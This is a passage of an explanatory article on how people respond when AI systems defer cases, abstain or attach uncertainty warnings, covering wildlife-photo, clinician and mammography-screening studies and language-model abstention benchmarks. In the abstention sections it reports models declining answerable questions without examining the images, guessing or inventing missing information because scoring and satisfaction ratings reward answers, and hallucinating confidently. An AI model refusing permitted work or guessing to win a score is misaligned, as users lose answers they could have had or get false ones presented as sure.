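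Showing the prediction hurt accuracy most on photographs the model had got wrong. With the prediction alone, participants were right on 41.9% of these, worse than guessing, compared with an average of 50.6% under the other three messages. People followed the model more when they were unsure of their own judgment.

Wrong predictions hurt people's accuracy more than correct ones helped it. Compared with no message, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and machine errors. People working without the model's prediction already agreed with it on most of the photographs it got right, so seeing it could improve few of their answers. They agreed with it on fewer than half of those it got wrong, which left more room for it to mislead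 them. By these figures, showing the prediction helps only if the model is right on more than 63% of deferred photographs, and it was right on 57.7% of all those it deferred.

The 58.4% isn't a true unaided baseline, because participants knew about the AI and some photographs carried a message that it had deferred. Participants may have assumed that photographs without the message were easy and looked at them less carefully, much as readers take unlabeled headlines to be true. This could account for some of the 3.5 points.

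Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They gave two wildlife experts the same survey. The deferral message helped both, but the relative effects of the four messages differed slightly between the two experts.

### A test with clinicians

There seems to be no direct replication, and the closest test found a different pattern. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen or buildup of carbon dioxide. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause it, alone or together, and each needs a different treatment.

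Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For half the clinicians, the AI showed a score for all three conditions. For the others, it hid scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and deliberately made about 11% of the hidden scores correct ones. Before continuing, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral expressed no opinion about the condition.

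The table covers only the conditions whose scores the system would hide. The last row is calculated from the error rates.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Ability to tell who needs treatment | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

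Clinicians did better when the model deferred than when it showed a wrong score, but not as well as they did unaided. The 7-point drop in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments is statistically clear, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so sensing that a case is difficult doesn't always improve judgment.

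The cutoff also moved about 0.13 toward not treating, as if the deferral were weak evidence against treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, despite the confirmation. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Developers who reviewed code near GPT-4's comments may have neglected other lines for a similar reason.

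Partial deferral could explain why the two experiments differ. Bondi and colleagues' participants saw either the model's whole answer or none of it, while the clinicians had to decide with some scores shown and others missing. Experience may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group also included more men, older clinicians and physicians.

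### Errors among the cases nobody sees

The wildlife system deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs and was right on 97.8% of the rest. The number of errors it made without any person looking is therefore about

$$(150{,}000 - 1{,}297) \times 0.022 \approx 3{,}300$$

The model alone would have made about 550 errors on the deferred photographs, so deferral gave people a chance to correct only about one in seven of all the model's mistakes. The wording of the message matters even less, since a gain of 3.5 points on 1,297 photographs is about 45 more correct answers.

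The model's errors on the photographs it did not defer are hard to find because its confidence in those answers was fairly high. The model would have got about 42% of the deferred photographs wrong, compared with 2.2% of the rest. A person checking the rest at random would open about 45 photographs to find one error.

It can still be sensible to leave the cases an AI decides alone unexamined. Bondi and colleagues estimate that deferring 1% of photographs would take people at most three hours a month, while reviewing them all would take about 300. On the balanced set of photographs they used to tune the system, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, so one person checking everything might make more mistakes than the model. Whether 3,300 errors are acceptable depends on the harm they cause. Miscounting a few zebras does little harm, but missing a cancer can be fatal.

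### Breast scans that fewer people read

Many European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. AI can score the scans so radiologists can spend less time on those that look safe.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from an AI's confidence scores when to accept its answer and when to defer to clinicians. Compared with double reading in a British program, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers calculated these results from decisions that radiologists had made years earlier in their ordinary work, so nobody received a deferred scan. Google DeepMind (2023) itself called the setting hypothetical. If radiologists judge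 deferred scans differently from ordinary ones, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study did, the results in practice will differ.

Three large studies tested AI in working programs and treated the apparently safe scans differently:

- In Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, in which the AI tagged scans as normal but radiologists still read them.
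- In Sweden, the MASAI trial gave scans scored 1 to 9 out of 10 to one radiologist and those scored 10 to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.
- In Spain, the AITIC trial classified scans scored 1 to 7 out of 10 as normal without any radiologist, as OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes.

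| | Women in the study | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | Change in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 461,818 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Not measured |
| MASAI | 105,915 | 6.4 | 5.0 | −44% |
| AITIC | 31,301 | 7.3 | 6.3 | −64% |

The MASAI figures in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. In all three studies, the AI also helped radiologists find cancers in the suspicious scans, so the higher detection rates don't show that reading the other scans less carefully is harmless.

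**One reader instead of two.** Cancers that appear between screenings are the best evidence about what a program missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published MASAI's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women, against 1.76 in the group given standard double reading. This is the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that the AI program was not much worse on this measure and may have been better. The AI program also caught a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with the same rate of false positives.

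This evidence supports an organization relying on the AI, because MASAI compared the new program with the old one. It can't show how carefully radiologists working alone read their scans.

In the Spanish trial, the AI program left the scans it classified as normal without a human reader, but every scan also went through standard double reading, which served as a check. Among the 19,917 scans classified as normal, double reading found 11 cancers, or one in about 1,800. Across all the women, the AI program and double reading together found cancer in one in 124. Nine of the 11 cancers were in three-dimensional scans, which made up less than half of the total. An audit that pooled both kinds of scan would have hidden that pattern.

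Screening with AI missed 24 cancers that double reading found, and it found 54 that double reading missed. Of the 24, 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with the AI's help, and 11 were in scans that no radiologist had read. The true number of cancers in the unread scans is probably higher than 11, since double reading misses some too and the trial's design ruled out counting cancers that appeared later. Screening with AI recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.8% for double reading.

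Leaving those scans unread saved almost 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. Standard double reading took about 316 readings for each cancer it found. A program short of radiologists could reasonably use that time elsewhere.

PRAIM comes closest to showing how radiologists respond when an AI tags a scan as normal. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. Some used a tab that listed only the normal-tagged scans, read through them one after another, and then switched to other software for the rest. They may have read the tagged scans faster because they trusted the tag, or just because those scans were easier. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't time radiologists who worked without the AI.

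PRAIM did have an unaided baseline for detection, because the AI also scored scans in the group whose radiologists never saw the results.

| Scans the AI rated normal | Radiologists could see the tag | Radiologists couldn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a panel for discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled for tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
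| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists who could see the tag found cancers at little more than half the rate of those who couldn't. That could mean they relied on the tag, but they sent about as many scans to the panel as the others did, which doesn't fit that explanation. There were so few cancers that chance could explain the gap. Radiologists also chose whether to use the AI for each scan, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

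In PRAIM, if a radiologist called a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Showing the alert only after the radiologist had assessed the scan protects independent judgment on the suspicious scans, but the normal tag was visible in the worklist before the radiologist opened the scan.

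### What a diet of hard cases does to people

Triage changes the mix of cases that people see. In the Spanish trial, about 2.1% of the scans that reached radiologists in the AI program contained a cancer that one of the programs found, compared with 0.8% of all scans. Radiologists should therefore be more willing to suspect cancer. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the evidence they need before recalling a woman falls by a factor of about 2.7. In the trial, they recalled about 15% of the women whose scans they read.

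People don't always adjust this well. The fraud analysts didn't when the share of fraud in the payments they reviewed rose to half. A deferral system trained on people's decisions from an ordinary mix of cases may therefore misjudge how accurate they will be on the cases it defers to them.

Hard cases may also be more tiring. Zhang and colleagues model a person whose accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases they have handled in a session. It first rises to a peak after a cases and then declines:

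$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\,(\rho/a)^2 & \text{before the peak} \\[4pt] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - b)}} & \text{after it} \end{cases}$$

The person's accuracy starts at w₀, peaks at w_peak and then declines toward w_base. The decline is halfway complete after b cases, and k sets how steep it is. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 100% over the first five cases, then falls to about 96% after 20 cases, 85% after 38 and 73% after 60. If the model is 80% sure of a case, the system should defer it to this person after 20 cases but keep it after 60. Cases the model decides don't tire the person, so the system can also decide some itself to save the person's attention for later ones.

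Mou and colleagues instead learn the pattern from a person's record. Their evidence for such drift includes nine people who labeled small photographs for a public dataset. All nine passed its attention checks, yet their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of a session. Most of the paper's tests used simulated experts, but one replayed the answers of three of these people. The method scored 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than one that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. The three had labeled an ordinary mix of photographs, so the test can't show how they would tire if they saw only hard ones.

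Both methods also treat every case as equally tiring. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on difficulty, and deferral systems tend to give people the harder cases. But triage can also greatly shorten the queue. The Spanish radiologists had 64% fewer scans to read, which may matter more than how hard each one was.

When a system adapts to a person's fatigue, the NPV of its silence can fall, as it does when the queue is long, because the system decides some cases it would have deferred earlier in the day. The system can measure the person's accuracy only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect that they have recovered after a break. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

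Neither method models skill that fades over months. A radiologist who rarely sees a normal scan may lose a sense of how much healthy breasts vary, but the screening studies weren't designed to detect this. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data come from radiologists' first period with the AI and that behavior may change with familiarity. If skill did fade, a system that tracked the person's accuracy would defer fewer cases to them, leaving them with even less practice.

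Mixing some automatically cleared cases into the queue, unmarked, would keep people in practice and make it harder for them to recognize which cases the AI had deferred to them. Adding a random 5% of the Spanish trial's unread scans would give radiologists about 1,000 more scans to read, a 9% increase. On average, those scans would include only about 0.5 of the 11 known missed cancers, so the extra reading would mainly provide practice.

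## Language models that decline to answer

When a language model declines to answer a question, the question goes back to the person who asked, who may know less about the subject than the model does, whereas a scan deferred by a screening program's AI goes to a radiologist. The person has to decide what to do next and may also draw a conclusion about the questions the model does answer, which is where the distinction between compliance and reliance applies.

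### Abstention and refusal

An abstention is a response in which a language model declines to answer and gives lack of knowledge as the reason. Models also refuse requests on policy grounds, such as danger or copyright. An abstention can be evidence about the accuracy of a model's other answers, but a policy refusal is not, because a chatbot that won't explain how to make a poison may have an accurate recipe.

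*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why a model should abstain. Nobody may know the answer, the question may rest on a false premise, or the model's training data may be out of date. The question may leave out essential information, as when a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without saying how much the dog weighs. The paper's definition of abstention also includes answers with caveats, which differ from a plain "I don't know" because the user still gets an answer.

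Research on policy refusals often uses "compliance" to mean a model's willingness to do what the user asks, which is unrelated to Meyer's use of the term.

### Two ways to read an abstention

The alarm terms can be applied to language models by treating each question as a case, which is bad if the model would get it wrong. An abstention then counts as a flag that means "look elsewhere," and an answer counts as silence, which implies that nothing is wrong. People comply when they respond to an abstention by finding the answer some other way, and they rely when they use the model's answers without checking them. The PPV is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, and the NPV is the share of its given answers that are right.

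Alternatively, an abstention is no advice at all, so it gives users no information about the model's other answers, just as a colleague who has no opinion about one restaurant has told you nothing about the others they recommend.

On the flag reading, people should trust a model's answers more and check them less if it sometimes abstains than if it answers everything. On the no-advice reading, abstentions should not affect how people judge the answers they get.

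How to interpret a model's abstentions depends on how well it picks the questions it declines. Suppose it would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. If it abstains on 20, of which it would have got 5 right, it answers the other 80 and gets 65 right, or 81%. The positive predictive value (PPV) of an abstention is 75%, since the model would have got 15 of the 20 declined questions wrong. In selective prediction terms, coverage (the share of questions answered) is 80% and selective risk (the error rate on those answers) is 19%.

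If the model had picked the 20 questions at random, it would have declined about 14 that it would have got right. That leaves about 56 right answers out of 80, or 70%, the same as before. The no-advice reading is correct for such a model.

Under Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the better-chosen abstentions raise the amount of evidence a user should need to overrule an answer. If wrongly rejecting an answer does as much harm as wrongly accepting one, a user of the model that answers everything should reject an answer when their own evidence against it is stronger than 70/30, or about 2.3 to 1. For the model that abstains, the threshold is 65/15, or about 4.3 to 1.

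By abstaining, the model also withholds five right answers from the user. With most alarms, people notice false alarms and overlook misses. Abstention reverses this, because a user who gets "I don't know" usually can't tell whether the model would have been right, but may well discover that an answer it gave was wrong.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Language models often guess when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the way developers test them. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement.) Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess might earn a point, and a wrong guess scores the same as abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave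 only partial credit.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated openly in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test demands. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering pays only when p is above t. This is Chow's rule for rejecting cases, with the cost of leaving a question undecided set at 1 − t. A threshold of .5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of .75 gives 3, and a threshold of .9 gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of .75, but its formula gives 3.)

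The table scores the model from the example under four rules.

| | Answers all 100 | Abstains on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 65 |
| Wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Score with no penalty | 70 | 65 |
| Score at t = .5 (penalty 1) | 40 | 50 |
| Score at t = .75 (penalty 3) | −20 | 20 |
| Score at t = .9 (penalty 9) | −200 | −70 |

The model scores lower on an ordinary leaderboard when it abstains. By declining 20 questions, it gives up 5 right answers and avoids 15 wrong ones, so abstaining raises its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 1/3. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of .25, the model's average chance of being right on those 20 questions. At the .9 threshold, even the abstaining model would do better to decline every question, for a score of 0, because it still answers many questions on which it is unsure.

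Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a few specialized hallucination tests can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They also argue that each question should state its threshold, because different uses call for different thresholds and the right level of caution is unclear when the threshold is hidden.

### How developers get models to abstain

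Language models don't naturally learn to abstain by imitating text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only this way should state false birthdays at least a fifth of the time. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

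*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, a 2024 comparison of methods, sorts the remedies into five groups:

- calibration, which sets a cutoff on the model's confidence
- training the model to abstain
- prompting, which asks the model whether it knows enough
- consistency checks, which look for disagreement among the model's own answers
- collaboration, which uses other models to find gaps

A consistency check, which compares a model's answers to the same question, would have caught the three birthdays. It can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, and Wang found that such errors are common in answers to questions about company filings.

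Training can build the scoring rule into the model. In the usual setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the model trains on questions with known answers and receives a positive reward for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty λ for a wrong answer. If the reward for a right answer is 1, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 therefore teaches a threshold of .5, and a penalty of 3 teaches .75. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead changes the reward for abstaining, and reports that moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably with little loss of performance, especially in larger models.

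A fixed penalty gives the model one threshold for every user. Someone settling a bet and someone checking a drug dose would get the same level of caution, and neither could see what the threshold was. Newer methods let it vary. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a single model to follow whatever target it receives, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) does this using a one-sentence cue in the prompt about how much an abstention is worth. If such a model follows its target accurately, a user who sets the threshold at .75 knows each answer has at least a 75% chance of being right.

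### How well current models abstain

The company Artificial Analysis runs one of the main public tests, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer 6,000 hard factual questions without web search and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of .5. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and abstentions. In alarm terms, this is roughly the miss rate.

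Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly. The table combines the published scores with figures calculated from them.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
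| Share right, among answers that were right or wrong | 93% | 76% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 is more useful to someone who can check every answer, and Carbon to someone who can't. The last row is only a rough guide, because Fable 5.1 might have abstained more often if the instructions had set a penalty of 3. The questions are also much harder than most that people ask, so the models should be right more often on everyday questions.

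A model that often abstains can still give unreliable answers. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, and only 42% of its answers marked either right or wrong were right. GPT-5 rarely abstained and got 39% of the questions right, and its corresponding figure was 44%. Someone who switched from GPT-5 to Haiku would have seen far more abstentions and answers that were no more reliable. Treating abstentions as flags justifies more trust in a model's answers only in comparison with the same model answering the same questions without abstaining.

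Caution may be starting to improve models' rankings. Artificial Analysis attributed the rise of Google's Gemini 4 Argon on its general index in September 2026 partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon's 4% hallucination rate is the lowest on the current version of the factual test.

Other tests use questions that have no valid answer. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets and mixed in answerable ones, so a model couldn't do well by always abstaining. They found that larger models abstained no better than smaller ones, and that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average. Some reasoning models made up the missing information. They tested models from 2025 or earlier.

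*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) calls the two possible errors "false abstention" and "false commitment," which correspond to a false alarm and a miss. It separates them by presenting each multiple-choice question on Arctic science twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place. "Abstain" is always an option.

In recent tests, models varied widely in how often they declined to answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested mostly smaller models on questions that they could not answer from the choices given. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose an answer 17% to 54% of the time, depending on the subject, and the Qwen models did so at least 90% of the time. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, ten models abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts at questions with too little evidence, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained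 in 5.

Several models that did well on *EarthRecord*'s unanswerable questions also declined many answerable ones. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of its attempts at questions about recognizing things in the images, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 got 12 of the 25 right every time. Astra had usually used only two tools when it abstained, and in most cases it had not looked at an image.

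"Look elsewhere" was good advice for those 12 questions because another model had the answer, but it wastes the user's time when nobody can answer the question. A user who sees only "I don't know" can't tell which kind of question they have asked, or how hard the model tried.

The way a person asks also affects whether a model abstains. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models statistics about companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of their responses. When it asked for practical advice on the same figures, they declined in only 7% to 18%. Asking them to reconsider the causal question restored their caution in at least 71% of cases. A manager who gets a confident recommendation therefore shouldn't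 treat the lack of an abstention as evidence that the figures support it.

### Whether people trust the remaining answers more

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the flag reading's main prediction in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of 599 American adults saw 18 general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as health, law and physics, with an AI system's response to each. The responses were true answers, false answers or abstentions, which Nahar and colleagues call refusals. The standard abstention read "I'm unable to answer that question." For some participants, the message also gave a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

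| Condition | True answers | False answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Few abstentions, with or without reasons | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Many abstentions, with or without reasons | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, and rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones. The ratings did not differ detectably among the five conditions (p = .79). Participants also did not think the AI was more confident in the answers it gave when it sometimes abstained. They took an abstention as a sign of low confidence about that question and apparently concluded nothing from it about the other answers.

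This fits the no-advice reading, but that reading was also correct in this experiment. Nahar and colleagues kept half the answers true in every condition, so the abstentions didn't make the rest more reliable. Participants who could see that many of the answers were false had good reason not to trust them more. Even if the AI had abstained only on questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen from 50% to just 56% with two abstentions and 64% with four, which would have justified a small rise in trust at most. The experiment therefore can't show whether people notice when abstentions do make the remaining answers more reliable.

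Pennycook and colleagues' warnings had a similarly weak effect on belief in unlabeled headlines. In both cases, people had to infer something about one item from a message attached to another.

The wording may also have mattered. People could read "I'm unable to answer that question" as a policy refusal, which would not be evidence about the AI's accuracy. The versions that gave reasons ruled out that reading, and accuracy ratings still didn't rise.

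Nahar and colleagues measured how participants rated answers, not whether they relied on them. Someone can rate an answer 3 out of 5 and still use it without checking. Participants couldn't look anything up, so the study can't show whether they would have checked fewer answers from an AI that abstains, or looked elsewhere when it abstained. The study also had no group that answered the questions without AI. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment that did record people's answers. In it, an AI persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of those answers.

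Participants were least satisfied with abstentions. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction was about 3.8 with true answers, about 3.0 with false answers (both calculated from the published averages), and 1.2 with unexplained abstentions. They rated false answers as less accurate but still preferred them to no answer. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions to 1.9 when there were only two abstentions, but had no clear effect when there were four.

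Despite this dissatisfaction, participants rated the system as a whole about equally in all five conditions. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the AI higher if it never abstained. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones.

Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who use such ratings to train models may teach the models to guess. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives 0 to both an abstention and a wrong answer, but in these satisfaction ratings an unexplained abstention scores about 1.8 points below a false answer, and even a rare, explained one scores about 1.1 points below. A model trained only to maximize such ratings would do best to answer every question, however unlikely it was to be right.

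## Language models that attach uncertainty warnings

A language model can attach an uncertainty warning to an answer instead of abstaining. The warning is a phrase, score or highlight that marks all or part of the answer as possibly wrong. Complying with the warning means checking the answer or giving it less weight. Relying means using an answer, or part of one, without checking it because it has no warning.

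### Four forms of warning

| Form | Example | Its silence |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | A line below the chat window reminding users that the model can make mistakes | None, because the notice never goes away |
| Hedge in words | "I'm not sure, but it seems..." | A plain answer |
| Number | "Confidence: 70%" | None if every answer has a number, though a high number works as an all-clear |
| Highlight | Red shading on a doubtful word or figure | The unshaded text in the same answer |

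An answer without an uncertainty warning is the hardest of these silences to interpret, because the model may be sure or may almost never hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites earlier findings that models rarely express their confidence in words unless the prompt asks them to.

A standing notice can't help a reader decide which answers to doubt. Bayes' rule shows why:

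$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{right})}$$

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers wrong and hedges on 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It hedges three times as often when it is wrong, so a hedged answer has a 56% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one 18%. If a notice instead appears on every answer, right or wrong, the chance of an error stays at 30% for each. Like a scam warning on every bank transfer, the notice doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

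A general disclaimer can remind people who overestimate a language model that it makes mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites a classroom study in which such a disclaimer reduced students' acceptance of a language model's wrong guidance. But a general disclaimer doesn't show readers which answers to doubt. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) observe in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all display such a disclaimer.

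### An answer with ten claims

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, three of them false, and the system highlights four, including two of the false ones.

| | Highlighted | Not highlighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| True | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Share false | 50% | 17% | 30% |

Half of highlighted claims are false (a PPV of 50%), and 83% of unhighlighted claims are true (an NPV of 83%). If a claim is not highlighted, the chance that it is false falls from 30% to 17%. If wrongly rejecting a claim does as much harm as wrongly accepting one, Meyer and Kuchar's formula implies that a reader with no highlighting system needs evidence of 2.3 to 1 against a claim before rejecting it. With the system, the reader needs 1 to 1 for a highlighted claim and 5 to 1 for an unhighlighted one.

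Whether the highlights help depends on how many claims the reader would have checked without them. Someone who checks only the four highlighted claims finds two of the three errors, while someone who checks four claims at random finds 1.2 on average. But a reader who would otherwise have checked all ten claims misses one error by checking only the highlighted ones. On average, people who would have checked more than two-thirds of the claims find fewer errors if they check only the highlighted ones.

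*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of separate passages, warns that a reader of a partly highlighted answer may reasonably infer that the system has checked the rest, when it hasn't. This inference is the implied truth effect within a single answer.

The false claims without highlights may also be the most convincing. Consistency checks, for example, miss errors that the model repeats every time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tested 14 hallucination detection methods on two language models and found that they mostly picked up uncertainty the model had already expressed, scoring openly uncertain answers higher than confident errors. Highlights based on such scores add little to passages that already sound doubtful and may miss confident errors.

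### Experiments on hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hedges. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group was shown no AI answers. The other three saw answers from an AI search engine, taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

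Kim and colleagues compared how people responded to hedged and unhedged answers, but the difference between the two combines compliance with reliance. Using the group that never saw a hedge as a baseline makes it possible to separate them.

| Share of answers people agreed with | Hedged | Unhedged |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | – | 80.9% |
| First-person hedges | 73.4% | 79.5% |
| Impersonal hedges | 70.9% | 84.7% |

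Compliance, measured as the drop in trust in hedged answers, was 7.5 points with first-person hedges and 10.0 with impersonal ones. Reliance on unhedged answers fell by 1.4 points with first-person hedges and rose by 3.8 with impersonal ones. For impersonal hedges, more than a quarter of the 13.8-point gap between hedged and unhedged answers may be extra trust in the unhedged ones. Kim and colleagues didn't test these differences from the group without hedges, and the margins of error are wide enough that the changes in reliance could be due to chance.

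A miss here is a wrong answer that the AI gave without a hedge. Participants did not do visibly worse on these questions than those whose AI never hedged. The group shown impersonal hedges got 32.8% of them right and the group shown first-person hedges got 43.6%, against 33.0% for the group without hedges. One participant did describe reliance, assuming that the AI was usually correct when it seemed confident.

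The hedges were added to answers at random, so they gave no evidence about which answers were wrong. First-person hedges still raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. A likely reason is that they led people to check the answers. People reported doing their own internet search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of those without one. Checking a right answer takes time but rarely makes the final answer wrong, so even an uninformative warning can help people who respond by checking.

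The group without AI did best, with 74.2% right. On the questions that the AI got wrong, this group got 64.7% right, while people who saw a hedged wrong answer got about half right. Complying with the hedges didn't undo the harm of seeing the wrong answers. The AI was far less accurate than current models, though, so these results exaggerate the advantage of working without AI.

Rathi and colleagues studied wording in several languages, with 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely." For each question, participants chose either to use the AI's answer or to look up the answer later. Rathi and colleagues count any use of the AI's answer as reliance, but in Meyer's sense it is reliance only when the wording contains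 no warning.

People chose to use about 65% of the answers with confident wording, such as "It is definitely." They used plain answers ("The answer is...") even more often, so they treated an answer with no stated confidence as at least as reassuring as an explicitly confident one. Because every participant saw both plain and hedged replies, the experiment can't show whether the hedges raised people's trust in the plain answers, as labels on some headlines raise trust in the unlabeled ones.

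### Experiments on highlights and scores

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) gave 120 people a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In each of three comparisons, they had to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw figures shaded red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the other figures shaded green, and a third saw no shading. The tool was mostly right in the first two comparisons. In the third, it often gave a wrong cargo figure, which was shaded red for the first two groups.

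In the third comparison, 26% of people who saw no shading chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red shading and 58% of those who saw both colors. The gain came mainly from compliance, because people who saw red searched again.

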